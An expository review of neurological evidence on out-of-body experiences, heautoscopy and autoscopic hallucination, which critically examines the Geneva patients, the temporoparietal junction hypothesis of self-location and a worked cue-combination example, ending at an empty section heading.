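# Out-of-body experiences and the temporoparietal junction as evidence about self-location

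## Self-location and the experiences that disturb it

In an out-of-body experience (OBE), a person who seems to be awake feels that they are outside their body, usually above it and often looking down at it. Blanke and Arzy (2005), in *The Out-of-Body Experience*, quote a typical report from the psychologist Irwin's collection. Someone lying in bed, close to sleep, had the distinct impression of being up at the ceiling and looking down at their body in the bed. This startled and frightened them, and they immediately felt that they were back in the bed.

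People in most of the world's cultures have described out-of-body experiences (OBEs). Healthy people have them, and so do patients with epilepsy, migraine and other brain disorders. Some parapsychologists took them as evidence that a non-physical part of the person leaves the body, while most psychological theories treated them as products of the imagination. Neurologists have mostly regarded them as a brief disorder in how the brain perceives the body. On this last view, if a seizure or a small electric current can change where a person feels they are, then the brain must also produce the ordinary feeling of being "in" one's body, and one can ask how it does so and which parts of it are involved.

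### Place, viewpoint and body

Self-location is where a person experiences themselves as being. Someone reading at a desk feels that they are at the desk without having to work it out. This feeling can be wrong. A passenger in a stationary train who sees the next train pull out may briefly feel that they are moving.

Viewpoint is the place and direction from which a person seems to see a scene. It normally lies behind the eyes, but it can shift in memory. Many people can recall a dinner as if from across the table, and see themselves in the scene, without doubting where they are as they remember it.

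Self-identification means experiencing a particular body as one's own. Someone who wakes with a numb arm partly loses this experience, because the arm feels like an object even though they know it is theirs. In the study of OBEs, the term refers to the whole body, not single limbs.

*Visual Perspectives in Episodic Memory and the Sense of Self* defines these notions more exactly: self-location is a point or region of space that would ordinarily fall inside the body as the person represents it, and viewpoint is the geometrical origin of the person's visual model of the world. The article calls viewpoint the "weak first-person perspective", while much of the neurological literature calls it the "visuospatial perspective". In ordinary waking life, these components coincide so reliably that nobody needs separate words for them. Clinicians need the distinction to describe patients who report one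 component in its usual place and another somewhere else.

### Autoscopic hallucination, heautoscopy and OBE

Neurologists group the OBE with two rarer experiences as autoscopic phenomena, because in all three the person has the impression of seeing their own body in the space around them. The three differ in where the person feels they are and where they seem to see from.

Blanke and Mohr (2005), in *Out-of-body experience, heautoscopy, and autoscopic hallucination of neurological origin*, illustrate autoscopic hallucination with a patient who suddenly noticed a seated figure on the left. The patient easily recognised the figure, which gave a friendly smile, as a younger and fresher self. The patient's own location and viewpoint did not change. Their example of an OBE is a man who felt as if he were floating below the ceiling in a far corner of the room and watching from there his own motionless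 body in bed with its eyes closed. Heautoscopy falls between these. The person sees a double but cannot easily say whether they are in their body or in the double, and *The bilocated mind* describes how self-location and viewpoint may alternate between the two positions or seem to be at both at once.

| Experience | Where does the person feel they are? | From where do they seem to see? |
|---|---|---|
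| Autoscopic hallucination | In their own body | From their own body |
| Heautoscopy | In the body, in the double, or in both; often they cannot decide | From the body and from the double's position, by turns or at once |
| OBE | Outside the body, usually above it | From that outside place, usually looking down |

Self-identification is harder to classify. According to *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, people with an autoscopic hallucination still experience the physical body as theirs, people in an OBE experience the illusory body as theirs, and people with heautoscopy may identify with either or both. The description of OBEs applies only if there is a second body to identify with, and many people report only a location outside the physical body.

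Blanke and Mohr's review of 113 published cases gives some evidence that these labels pick out different disorders rather than just sorting patients' stories. They kept the 41 cases in which the patient had circumscribed brain damage and had described enough to classify: 20 autoscopic hallucinations, 10 cases of heautoscopy and 11 OBEs. Half of the heautoscopy patients and none of the others felt they were in two places, but this proves little because felt location was part of how the cases were labelled. Loss of sight in one half of the visual field is better evidence because it plays no part in the definitions. It affected 11 of the 20 patients with autoscopic hallucination, one of the 10 with heautoscopy and none of those with OBEs. False sensations of movement or balance were more common in heautoscopy (6 of 10) and OBEs (6 of 11) than in autoscopic hallucination (4 of 20).

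This pattern suggests that autoscopic hallucination is mainly a disorder of vision, and that the other two experiences also involve the sense of where the body is and how it is moving. The evidence for the visual difference is stronger. Blanke and Mohr made 26 comparisons without correcting for their number, and an ordinary correction would leave the difference in visual loss significant (p = 0.0004) but not the difference in movement sensations (p = 0.04). They concede that the old reports are patchy and that they used their statistics "at the limits of their legitimacy".

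Researchers use "autoscopy" in different senses. Blanke, Landis and colleagues (2004), in *Out-of-body experience and autoscopy of neurological origin*, described six patients in Geneva, and much of the later work builds on that paper. Its tables divide the experiences into OBE and "autoscopy", with four patients under the second heading. Three of these saw from two viewpoints and so had heautoscopy, as the paper's discussion acknowledges; only one had an autoscopic hallucination in the narrow sense. The distinction matters because the paper reports abnormal sensations of movement or balance in three of its four autoscopy patients, and those are the three with heautoscopy. Blanke and Arzy also use "autoscopy" for one component of an OBE, the sight of one's own body, while Reis, Cardoso and colleagues (2025), in *The Double Within*, use the word only for the hallucination.

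Authors also disagree about what an OBE must include. Blanke and Arzy require a felt location outside the body, a distant and elevated viewpoint, and the sight of one's own body from there. Others count any felt displacement from the body, with or without the view. While the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield was electrically stimulating a patient's brain, the patient exclaimed that he was leaving his body. Blanke and Thut (2006) point out in *Inducing out-of-body experiences* that Penfield's account leaves open whether the patient saw his body or from where he seemed to look. He therefore had an OBE on the broad definition, but we can't tell whether he had one on the strict definition. The broad definition is more useful for questions about self-location because it depends on where the person feels they are, with the view left as a separate question.

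### The temporoparietal junction

The debate centres on a brain region called the temporoparietal junction (TPJ). It lies above and behind the ear, where the temporal lobe meets the parietal lobe at the back end of a long groove called the Sylvian fissure. It includes parts of the angular and supramarginal gyri, which are folds of the parietal lobe, and the rear part of the superior temporal gyrus just below them. Each hemisphere has one TPJ.

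Information from vision, hearing, touch, proprioception and the vestibular system converges at the temporoparietal junction. Proprioception is the sense of limb position, which comes from muscles and joints. Vestibular signals begin in the inner ear and carry information about gravity, balance and head movement. When the brain processes gravity incorrectly, people may feel that they are floating, rising or upside down. Some healthy people feel upside down during the weightless phase of a parabolic flight.

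Multisensory integration combines signals from vision, touch, proprioception and balance into one estimate, in this case of the body's location and posture. The signals usually agree, but when they conflict, the brain has to weigh them. In an example from Blanke and colleagues, the brain may discard a proprioceptive signal as noise because it conflicts with vision, touch and balance. They propose that multisensory integration at the TPJ normally determines self-location and that an OBE occurs when this integration fails.

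Brain imaging in healthy people offers some background support. Blanke and Thut cite work in which the TPJ responded to a conflict between the seen and felt positions of people's own arms. But they also list studies that link the region to perceiving other people's bodies, imagining another viewpoint, and telling oneself apart from others. TPJ activity could reflect any of these processes, so it does not by itself show that the brain is working out where the person is.

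The temporoparietal junction (TPJ) is also hard to delimit. The term refers to the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, which has no boundary of its own, and researchers draw the line according to their method and question. In the Geneva study, the patients' lesions overlapped most at the front of the angular gyrus and the back of the superior temporal gyrus. The same paper places the core of the human vestibular cortex at the TPJ "and/or" the posterior insula, which is buried inside the Sylvian fissure. Two years later, Blanke and Thut described that core as lying at the TPJ and including the posterior insula. Whether a patient with damage confined to the insula counts for or against the hypothesis could therefore depend on which description is used.

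### How researchers connect an experience with a place in the brain

Most of the relevant patients have epilepsy; 9 of the 11 OBE patients in Blanke and Mohr's review had epileptic seizures. A focal seizure starts as abnormal electrical activity in one part of the brain. The patient's experience at the onset is a clue to what that part normally does, although the activity may already have spread by the time the experience begins.

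If drugs do not control the seizures and scalp recordings cannot locate their source, surgeons may lay a grid of electrodes on the surface of the brain. Two of the Geneva patients had such grids, with 88 and 102 electrodes. Doctors use the grids to record where seizures begin and pass small currents through them to find areas that an operation must spare, such as those for language. Occasionally, a current produces an OBE. Researchers usually infer that the cells under the electrode are responsible, which Blanke and colleagues state as an assumption. A grid also covers only the part of the brain that the doctors had medical reasons to examine, so it provides no evidence about the rest.

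In lesion overlap analysis, researchers transfer each patient's damaged or seizing area onto a picture of a single brain and look for the spot that most of the areas share. Blanke and colleagues did this for five patients, drawing all the areas on one left hemisphere, including those from the right. Four of the five areas met at the TPJ. Blanke and Thut's map of 13 OBE patients also peaks there, but it is much cruder than it looks. For most patients they had only written descriptions from old case reports, and where a report gave "right temporal", they marked the entire temporal lobe. Such a mark adds equally to every point in the lobe, so the peak's position within the lobe depends on the few patients whose lesions were known more precisely, three of whom came from the Geneva study.

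The choice of cases is also questionable. Blanke and Thut's map includes two of Penfield's patients, although they acknowledge that the descriptions are too thin to classify confidently as OBEs. Blanke and Mohr had left two Penfield cases out of their review because they lacked detail. Even a good overlap map includes only people who had the experience, so it cannot show how many others have damage in the same place but never have an OBE.

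### How common OBEs are, and why single cases matter

About one person in ten has had an OBE, according to the surveys that Blanke and colleagues cite. Psi Encyclopedia's *Out-of-Body Experience (OBE)*, a reference page from a society for psychical research, reports rates of roughly 6 to 14 per cent in surveys of random samples, with a mean near 9.3. The publisher has a stake in the subject, but its figures roughly agree with the neurologists' estimate. Some of the spread presumably comes from wording, since more people should say yes if asked only whether they have ever felt outside their body than if also asked whether they saw it from above.

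Ten per cent is a lifetime figure, and most people who have an OBE have only one or two, which last seconds or minutes and come without warning. There is almost no chance of one happening while the person is lying in a scanner or wearing electrodes. Researchers therefore depend on people's memories, which are sometimes years old, and on patients whose illness makes the episodes recur.

Even then, recording an episode takes luck. Anzellotti, Onofrj and colleagues (2011), in *Autoscopic phenomena*, recorded one in a 40-year-old teacher with heautoscopy, who saw her double every day. They filmed her while recording her brain's electrical activity and asked her to signal when the double appeared. She raised her hand as a discharge began over the right central and parietal region. Within seconds it had spread to the right frontal and temporal region and then to the left hemisphere, and she stopped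 answering questions. The whole discharge lasted about 30 seconds. The recording therefore shows when the double appeared, but her statement that she had felt she was in two places comes from an interview afterwards.

Electrical stimulation avoids much of this trouble because doctors choose when to apply it, can question the patient immediately and can repeat the same current. In the Geneva study, doctors did this with one woman, who had never had an OBE before. Her experience lasted about two seconds, and two further stimulations brought it back.

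## The Geneva patients and the temporoparietal hypothesis

Olaf Blanke, Stephanie Ortigue, Theodor Landis and Margitta Seeck first described the woman, a 43-year-old with epilepsy, in a one-page paper in *Nature* in 2002. They claimed in the subtitle to have found the brain area that produces OBEs. She is also Patient 3 in the 2004 paper on the six Geneva patients, where Blanke and colleagues set out a theory of how OBEs arise.

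### The 2002 stimulation

Her seizures usually started with a strange feeling in the upper abdomen, and then all sounds became fainter. A brain scan showed no damage, so the doctors implanted electrodes to find the source. The recordings showed that the seizures began in the right amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and the cortex immediately around it. The electrode that produced the OBE was elsewhere, over the point where the back of the right superior temporal gyrus meets the angular gyrus.

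Her sensations depended on the strength of the current. At 2.0 to 2.5 milliamperes (mA), according to Blanke and Thut, she had only vestibular sensations. Holden, Long and MacLurg (2006), in *Out-of-Body Experiences*, quote her descriptions of "sinking into the bed" or "falling from a height" from the *Nature* paper. The doctors then applied 3.5 mA for two seconds, and she said, "I see myself lying in bed, from above, but I only see my legs." She felt that she was floating about two metres above the bed, with her back almost touching the ceiling. She saw her legs and lower trunk, the table beside the bed, the window and the three other people in the room. Two more stimulations at 3.5 mA produced the same experience. Sandra Blakeslee's newspaper article *Out-of-Body Experience? Your Brain Is to Blame* adds that when the current stopped, the patient said she was "back on the table" and asked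 what had happened.

With the current at 4.0 to 4.5 mA, the doctors asked her to look at her own limbs. Her outstretched legs seemed to grow shorter. When she held out both arms, only the left one, on the side opposite the electrode, seemed to shorten. When she bent her knees, her legs seemed to rush towards her face, and she moved to avoid them. With her eyes closed, she felt her upper body moving towards her legs but had no OBE or limb illusion.

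Disturbing one small area therefore produced false sensations of movement, OBEs and distortions of single limbs. Blanke and Thut take this as a sign that illusions about a limb and illusions about the whole body have similar mechanisms. They also stress that the OBEs came when the patient was looking straight ahead and the limb illusions when she was looking at her limbs. But the OBEs came at 3.5 mA and the limb illusions at 4.0 mA or more, so either her gaze or the stronger current could explain the difference.

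The Geneva case is more informative than Penfield's because the electrode was away from the patient's seizure focus. When Penfield's patient exclaimed that he was leaving his body, the current was passing through his epileptic focus, in an area where surgeons had already operated. It had also set off a seizure, with an unpleasant taste, swallowing movements and confusion, so his experience could have come from any area the seizure had reached. The Geneva patient stayed fully conscious, and Blanke and Arzy list the tissue under her electrode as normal.

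"Normal" may be too strong, because her brain may have been unusually prone to producing an OBE. She had occasionally had a dreamlike impression of flying, and had sometimes felt that somebody was standing behind her. Tests also found visual agnosia, a difficulty in recognising things by sight. Blanke and colleagues count the agnosia among the signs that her illness involved the rear outer part of the cortex, which is where the electrode lay.

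### Did she have an out-of-body experience?

Holden and her co-authors, who study near-death experiences, published their critique in a journal on that subject. They accept that the patient's experience fits the usual definitions of an OBE, but they argue that it hardly resembles spontaneous OBEs and was really a distortion of the body's image.

Holden and her co-authors compare the Geneva patient with an English patient from a collection that Celia Green published in 1968. He was coming round from an anaesthetic after doctors had treated his displaced foot, and he seemed to look down at his hospital bed from a corner of the room. He saw the bedclothes heaped over a frame and two rings of white plaster against the pink skin of his leg. Once awake, he raised himself and saw exactly the same arrangement. Holden and her co-authors list four differences. The Geneva patient saw only part of her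 body; she did not see her head, which was being treated; her limbs changed length; and they appeared to move. They call her experience "fragmentary, distorted, and illusory". The University of Virginia's *Review of "Stimulating illusory own-body perceptions"* similarly objects that the Geneva team confused induced illusions with spontaneous OBEs.

Much of this objection confuses the effects of separate stimulations. The patient's limbs appeared to shorten and move under a stronger current, when she was looking at them from her ordinary position. Nobody reports that this happened while she felt she was at the ceiling. Holden and her co-authors also suggest that she was not lucid, since she must have been confused to find her limbs in their usual place after taking evasive action. But she took evasive action during a limb illusion, so it is not evidence of how clear-headed she was during the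 OBEs.

The incomplete body is a real difference, but the comparison with the English patient exaggerates it. Holden and her co-authors say that he saw his entire body, yet the passage they quote mentions only his legs. Blanke and colleagues concede that most people who see their own body from outside see all of it, as their other two OBE patients did. They also cite older reports of partial bodies, some from healthy people. The comparison involving the Geneva woman's head rests on one man who happened to see his own plaster, and many OBEs occur when nobody is under treatment.

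The patient meets even Blanke's strict definition of an OBE, provided that seeing her legs and lower trunk counts as seeing her body. She also meets a definition by the neuropsychologist Peter Brugger, cited in *Leaving Body and Life Behind* (Blanke and Dieguez, 2009), which requires a distant viewpoint but not the sight of one's body. So she did have an OBE, but it may have been an unusual one, and the more unusual it was, the less we can learn from it about OBEs in general.

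Holden and colleagues argue more convincingly that the subtitle in *Nature* claimed too much, because one patient cannot show that researchers have found *the* part of the brain that induces OBEs. Blanke was more careful when he told Swissinfo that the result "suggests that this experience is related to a specific part of the brain". Holden and her colleagues also argue that some people perceive events accurately while their brains are inactive, but their objection to generalising from one patient would hold without that claim.

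### The six patients

The 2004 paper was an attempt to go beyond the single case. It combined brain scans and recordings with interviews of six patients about what they had seen and felt. Three patients had had OBEs, and four had had an autoscopic hallucination or heautoscopy. Patient 2 is in both groups because she had an OBE before an operation on her left temporal lobe and heautoscopy after it.

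The three OBEs differ more than the shared label suggests. Patient 1 had a tumour towards the back of the right hemisphere, and her seizures could begin with a feeling of rising straight up, with vertigo and fear. She saw herself lying on the ground with strangers standing or moving around her. She kept rising until the land below looked like a map in a geography book, then fell back to earth. The scene was always outdoors, on a green meadow or hill. Patient 2 woke in bed feeling that she was at the ceiling, and saw herself in the bed below with a man in the room. She described this as dreamlike and was very frightened, whereas Patient 3, the woman under stimulation, was surprised and intrigued but not afraid.

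Only Patient 6 had a pure autoscopic hallucination. She saw a flat, motionless image of her own face and upper body about a metre in front of her, as if in a mirror. The remaining cases, in which patients saw from two viewpoints, raise the separate question of whether a person can feel located in two places.

Five of the six patients, all but Patient 6, reported vestibular sensations. All three OBE patients felt that they were flying or floating. This association is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who feel they are at the ceiling with nothing underneath them will naturally say they are floating. The weak-current trials with Patient 3 are better evidence, because she felt herself sinking or falling without feeling outside her body, so the vestibular sensation was not just another way of describing an OBE.

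#### Where the damage was

The researchers marked the brain area that seemed to be responsible in five of the six patients. They could not do this for Patient 4, whose scans and recordings showed nothing abnormal. The marked areas are based on different kinds of evidence. Patient 2's is where electrodes on her brain had recorded the start of her seizures, and Patient 3's is where the doctors had applied the current. For Patient 6, the researchers relied on a scan of the brain's metabolism and on electrical recordings from the scalp.

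The abnormal or stimulated area involved the angular gyrus in all five patients, and four of the five areas overlapped at the TPJ. However, the areas had all been drawn on the left hemisphere of Patient 5. They were actually on the right in Patients 1 and 3 and on the left in Patients 2, 5 and 6, so no single spot can have been common to more than three patients. Of the three OBE patients, two had the area on the right and one on the left.

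Drawing both sides on one hemisphere is reasonable if the left and right TPJ do the same job, but Blanke and his co-authors have also argued that the right side matters more for OBEs. Blanke and Arzy report right-sided damage in 75 per cent of cases and list ten OBE patients, six with the abnormality on the right, two on the left and two on both sides. Six of the eight one-sided cases is 75 per cent, but a fair coin would give six or more heads in eight throws about one time in seven, so the evidence for a difference between the sides is weak. If the difference is real, however, adding left-sided and right-sided cases together is harder to justify.

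Seven of the ten patients on the list came from earlier reports by other doctors, which place the abnormality in the temporal lobe, the parietal lobe, or the temporal lobe together with the frontal or occipital lobe. Only the three Geneva patients are listed with abnormalities in both the temporal and the parietal lobe. This does not count against the TPJ, because many of the older locations came from scalp recordings, and an abnormality described as "temporal" could well have reached the junction. But the precise evidence linking OBEs to the TPJ came almost entirely from the Geneva group's three patients.

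The overlap map also mixes different experiences. Patient 5 had heautoscopy and Patient 6 an autoscopic hallucination, so the map shows what autoscopic phenomena as a group may have in common. When Blanke and Dieguez reprinted it in 2009, their caption described all five patients as having OBEs, although only three did.

#### The patients' posture

Blanke and colleagues also report that OBEs began when patients were lying down, while the other experiences mostly began when they were sitting or standing. They take this as a sign that touch and posture help shape the experience, since lying on a mattress produces different signals than sitting upright in a chair.

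They state that all three OBE patients were lying on their backs beforehand, but they had observed this in only two. Patient 1 could not remember her posture and said that her OBEs came on in any position. She had seen her body lying down during the experience, but that is not evidence of her actual posture. The other two were in bed for ordinary reasons, sleep for Patient 2 and tests for Patient 3. The video of Patient 2's seizure also shows her sitting up, so even her posture during the OBE is slightly uncertain. Green's survey better supports a link between lying down and OBEs, since 75 per cent of the OBEs it recorded happened to people who were lying down. But that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people are lying down when they are drowsy, ill or relaxed, since OBEs may be more likely in those conditions anyway.

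### The double-failure model

Blanke and colleagues propose that an OBE requires two failures at once: signals about the body itself conflict with each other, and vestibular signals conflict with what the person sees of the surroundings. They present this as speculation.

1. In the ordinary case, the pressure of the mattress, the felt position of the limbs and the sight of the body under the blanket all fit together. The brain combines them into one representation of the body. Vestibular signals indicate which way is down, and this fits the visual scene, with the ceiling above and the floor below.
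2. Touch, posture and vision of the body then come into conflict. Normally the brain suppresses the signal that does not fit. If the conflict is strong and lasts long enough, the brain may form two representations of the body, so that the person sees their body in one place and feels it in another. The authors compare this with patients who have an extra phantom limb after brain damage, except that here the whole body is duplicated.
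3. Vestibular signals come into conflict with the visual scene. The authors suspect the signals that originate in the otolith organs, the parts of the inner ear that respond to gravity and to movement in a straight line. A fault in how the brain handles these signals could make a person feel lifted, weightless or turned over.
4. With both conflicts present, the felt body is up at the ceiling and facing down, and the seen body remains in the bed.

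The argument for requiring both failures is that either can occur alone, and then it does not usually produce an OBE. Experimenters can create a conflict between body signals by vibrating the muscles or tendons of a limb, which makes people feel the limb in a position it is not in, sometimes an impossible one, but they do not generally see a double of themselves. A conflict between vestibular signals and the visual scene occurs in the room-tilt illusion, in which the whole room appears upside down, and in the inversion illusion, in which people feel upside down themselves. According to Blanke and Arzy, people with these two illusions neither feel outside their body nor see it from elsewhere.

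The comparison with these illusions also helps to explain why the patients' felt bodies faced down while their real bodies faced up, even though none of them felt themselves turning over. The room-tilt and inversion illusions also come on suddenly, usually involve an exact half-turn, and can end when the person moves or closes their eyes. Patient 3 had no OBE with her eyes closed, which fits a theory in which vision is one side of the conflict.

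#### How the degrees are meant to work

In the model, all three autoscopic phenomena involve a conflict between body signals, but they differ in how strong and stable the vestibular failure is. In an autoscopic hallucination, the failure is weak or absent, and the person sees a double but still feels located in their own body. In an OBE, the failure is strong, and the person feels located at a distance from their body. In heautoscopy, the failure is unstable, and the person's viewpoint shifts between the body and the double.

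The model is simple, since one quantity accounts for three experiences. It predicts that vestibular sensations will be rarest in autoscopic hallucination, more common in heautoscopy and most common in OBEs. In the 2004 series, the only evidence for the low end of the scale comes from Patient 6. In Blanke and Mohr's larger review, such sensations were least common in autoscopic hallucination, as predicted, but practically as common in heautoscopy as in OBEs. Five of the 11 OBE patients had no recorded vestibular sensation, although the model requires a vestibular failure. The sensations may have gone unrecorded, since old case reports often omit details, or a vestibular failure might shift a person's felt location without producing any separate sensation. The second explanation would make the vestibular failure very hard to test by asking patients what they felt.

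Two of the Geneva patients also fit the model poorly. Patient 3 sank or fell under the weak current and floated upwards under the stronger one. More of the same disturbance should have made her sink further, so the strength of the failure cannot be the whole explanation. Patient 1 saw a meadow instead of the room she was in. Step 3 requires a conflict between vestibular signals and the visual scene, but her visual scene was a hallucination. The seizure may have produced both the rising sensation and the landscape, without any conflict between them.

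Nobody measured either conflict directly. The conflict between body signals was inferred from three observations: three of the six patients had had limb illusions at some time, several patients saw only part of their body, and there was a pattern in the patients' postures. These observations are compatible with the model, but none shows that touch, posture and vision disagreed during an OBE.

### A worked example of combining signals

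Blanke and colleagues write that the brain must "integrate and weigh the evidence" from the different senses, but they give no equation. A standard way of making the idea precise is reliability-weighted averaging. Each signal gives an estimate of some quantity, and the more reliable a signal is, the more it counts. Reliability here is one divided by the square of the signal's standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the signal scatters. For two signals that give the values x₁ and x₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is

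(x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone is lying in bed, and the quantity being estimated is their height above the mattress. Touch, posture and vision of the body together put them at 0 m, while a vestibular fault puts them at 2 m. If the body signals have an SD of 0.1 m and the vestibular signals an SD of 1 m, the weights are 100 and 1, and the combined estimate is 2/101, or about 0.02 m. The person feels that they are in bed, even though the vestibular signals are wrong by 2 m.

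Now suppose the values of both signals stay the same, but the body signals become very noisy, with an SD of 2 m, and the vestibular signals become more reliable, with an SD of 0.5 m. The weights become 0.25 and 4, and the estimate is 8/4.25, or about 1.88 m, so the person feels that they are near the ceiling.

Changing one SD at a time shows which change does most of the work:

| SD of body signals (value 0 m) | SD of vestibular signals (value 2 m) | Estimated height |
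|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1 m | 0.02 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 0.08 m |
| 2 m | 1 m | 1.60 m |
| 2 m | 0.5 m | 1.88 m |

Making the vestibular signals more reliable shifts the person's estimated location by a few centimetres, while making the body signals unreliable shifts it by more than a metre and a half. This clarifies the claim that an OBE requires two failures, a vestibular error and unreliable body signals. If the vestibular signals also gave the correct location, 0 m, the estimate would stay there however noisy the body signals became. If the body signals stayed reliable, a vestibular error of 2 m would hardly change the estimate.

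The example makes an important simplification by treating the inner ear as if it measured height. The otolith organs respond to tilt and to changes in speed, so the brain would have to work out height from those signals over time or get it from another source, such as its knowledge of where the ceiling is.

Averaging also leaves out much of what the patients described. It yields a single position, so it can explain why a person feels they are at the ceiling but not why they also see a body in the bed. For that, the brain would need to keep two representations separate, as step 2 of the model proposes. Averaging also cannot explain why some patients with heautoscopy report feeling that they are in two places at once.

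A formula for Patient 3's apparent height above the bed also does not explain how her brain produced the view from there. Her eyes received light where her head lay, on the bed, yet she seemed to see the table, the window and three people from above. Her brain must have constructed this view from memory, imagination or what she had seen a moment before.

Very large conflicts between signals pose a further difficulty. If one signal places a person in bed and another places them two metres above it, the brain might treat one as an error and ignore it. Blanke and colleagues suggest this when they say that the brain discards a discrepant signal as noise. Discarding signals would make the person's perceived location jump between the bed and the ceiling, whereas averaging them would allow every height in between. Patients 2 and 3 found themselves near the ceiling immediately, which looks more like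 a jump. Patient 1 rose continuously, but far beyond any height that a signal about her real surroundings could have supplied.

### Three claims about the temporoparietal junction

The *TPJ hypothesis* proposes that integration at the TPJ determines self-location and that this integration fails in an OBE. Separating the hypothesis into three claims is useful because they need different kinds of evidence, though discussions of the Geneva patients often treat it as a single claim.

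**Disturbing the TPJ can cause an OBE.** One good case is enough to establish this, and Patient 3 is a fairly good one. She had never had an OBE before, the experience began when the current was applied, and it came back twice when the doctors repeated the stimulation. The main doubt is about which tissue produced the experience, since cortical areas are connected to distant ones and a current applied at one point may change activity at others. Strictly speaking, the case shows only that stimulating the brain at the TPJ can cause an OBE. Finding out how often such stimulation works would require more patients. Doctors have since reported related experiences in a man treated for tinnitus and in a patient with a brain tumour.

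Blanke and colleagues come close to claiming that every OBE involves the TPJ when they argue that both failures are necessary for an OBE and that both result from a brief disturbance of the TPJ. One clear exception would refute this claim. Three OBE patients with abnormal or stimulated tissue in roughly the right place are weak evidence for a claim about everyone, including the healthy people who have most OBEs and whose brains nobody was recording at the time. Greyson, Fountain and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-body experiences associated with seizures*, interviewed 100 patients with seizures and found seven who reported an OBE during one. The location of the seizure focus did not distinguish these seven from the rest. This is not a clear exception either, because most of the seven had had only one or two OBEs, years earlier, and nobody could link the experience to brain activity during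 that particular seizure.

The claim also risks becoming impossible to refute, because the TPJ has no agreed boundary. Blanke and Thut place the stimulation sites in both of Penfield's patients at the right TPJ, but in the man who said he was leaving his body, the electrode was two centimetres deep in the Sylvian fissure, close to the insula. If the TPJ extends that far, it covers many more cases, but saying that they all involve the TPJ tells us less.

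**Integration at the TPJ normally fixes self-location.** This claim about healthy people matters most for understanding self-location, but it doesn't follow from the claim that disturbing the TPJ can cause an OBE. Three possible roles for the TPJ all predict that stimulation there could cause one. The TPJ might combine the signals and produce the feeling of being in a particular place. It might pass signals on to another area that does this, so that disturbing the TPJ would give that area false information. Or it might help people imagine a scene from another viewpoint, and the current might have made an imagined view so vivid that the patient took it for her real location.

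In their conclusion, Blanke and Arzy call the TPJ a key site for processing the self, but they also list the prefrontal cortex, the insula, the precuneus (an area on the inner surface of the parietal lobe) and several other areas that take part. Failures in different parts of such a network could produce the same experience.

Patients 1 and 2 also give reason for caution, because they had permanent abnormalities in or near the TPJ but their OBEs came during seizures. If the damaged tissue alone kept them feeling located in their bodies, one would expect their sense of location to be disturbed all the time. Perhaps the TPJ in the other hemisphere was enough, or perhaps the damaged side still worked well between seizures. A seizure or an electric current also sends abnormal signals to areas that are still working, which missing tissue cannot do. These patients' experiences may therefore depend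 as much on how the rest of the brain responded to those signals as on what the TPJ had stopped doing.

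## Patients who felt they were in two places

In an OBE, a person's self-location shifts, but they still feel that they are in one place. Some patients with heautoscopy say they were in two places at once. If that is literally true, self-location need not be a single place. But "I was in both places" can mean several things, and many of the patients' fuller descriptions don't support the most literal reading.

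### Three Geneva patients with two viewpoints

Before her operation, Patient 2 had ordinary OBEs with a single viewpoint near the ceiling. Surgeons then removed the middle part of her left superior and middle temporal gyri. Her seizures became rarer and shorter, but during some of them she now felt as if she were standing at the foot of her bed and looking down at herself from behind. She saw the back of her head and her upper body, without arms, as if through a telescope. During the same experience, she also saw the wall immediately in front of her from where her body was. When the doctors asked which position she thought she was at, she answered, "I am at both positions at the same time." She did not feel that she was out of her body.

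Her answer of "both" deserves some weight because the question invited her to choose one position. She had also described her earlier OBEs quite differently, so this was not just her usual way of talking about seizures.

Blanke and colleagues mapped only the seizures she had before the operation, which were the ones with OBEs. They do not report where the later seizures began, which could have been in the remains of the old focus or somewhere else, so it is unclear whether the operation caused the change. Her case shows that one person's brain can produce both experiences, but it does not identify the tissue responsible for the difference.

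Patient 4 was sitting in his living room when he heard his wife ask loudly whether he was all right. He felt himself rise slowly, chair and all, to about three metres. A second body then came out of his raised body and kept floating upwards, and he saw it from behind, still seated. He saw and heard his wife in rapid alternation from above and from directly in front, as if his chair had never left the floor. The doctors suspected a brief loss of blood supply connected with his migraines.

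Patient 5 was in hospital with fever, disorientation and a severe loss of language. A seizure began while a nurse was adjusting a catheter in his arm. He became convinced that she wanted to poison him, and felt himself rotate slowly backwards until he was lying flat. Behind the nurse he saw himself standing, ten years younger and in different clothes, and this double later started a fight with the staff. His view switched a few times between the ceiling, as seen lying flat, and the scene as he would have seen it from his chair.

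In these two men, the viewpoint alternated between the body's actual position and the position where a false sensation of rising or turning had put it. The double was in a third place, and neither man reported seeing anything from there. This differs from most descriptions of heautoscopy, in which the viewpoint shifts between the body and the double. The men's alternation looks like a vestibular error that came and went, which fits the double-failure model, where heautoscopy results from an unstable vestibular fault.

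Patient 2 fits the model less well. In their results, Blanke and colleagues call her two viewpoints simultaneous, but in their discussion they write as if all three patients had alternated rapidly between viewpoints. An unstable fault explains alternation but doesn't obviously explain two views at once.

### The teacher with a right parietal focus

The teacher whose seizure Anzellotti and colleagues filmed also reported being in two places. She had seen her double since early adolescence, each time for less than a minute. The double did whatever she was doing, and if she held something in her right hand, it held the same thing in its right hand, unlike a reflection. She said she had access to its thoughts. The experience terrified her, and she gave it as the reason for two suicide attempts.

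Anzellotti and colleagues take the right parietal discharge during the filmed seizure as confirmation that the TPJ is involved. But a scalp electrode over the parietal lobe cannot distinguish activity in the TPJ from activity in the cortex beside it. Other tests were also inconclusive. A chemical scan of both TPJs was normal, and a scan between seizures showed reduced activity in the parietal and occipital lobes on both sides.

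Her testimony about location is also less clear than the word "bilocation" suggests. Before the recording, she could not clearly say where she was during an episode, and she described herself as projected out of her body. She spoke of being in two places in the interview after the filmed seizure. She did not mention any clouding of consciousness in that interview, although she had stopped answering questions during the seizure. She therefore seems to have had a gap in awareness that she did not know about, and may have pieced the episode together later.

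Anzellotti and colleagues write that heautoscopy places the self in the illusory body, but also that the "ego" stays within the real one. Those statements are compatible only if "self" and "ego" refer to different things, and Anzellotti and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Damage to the insula

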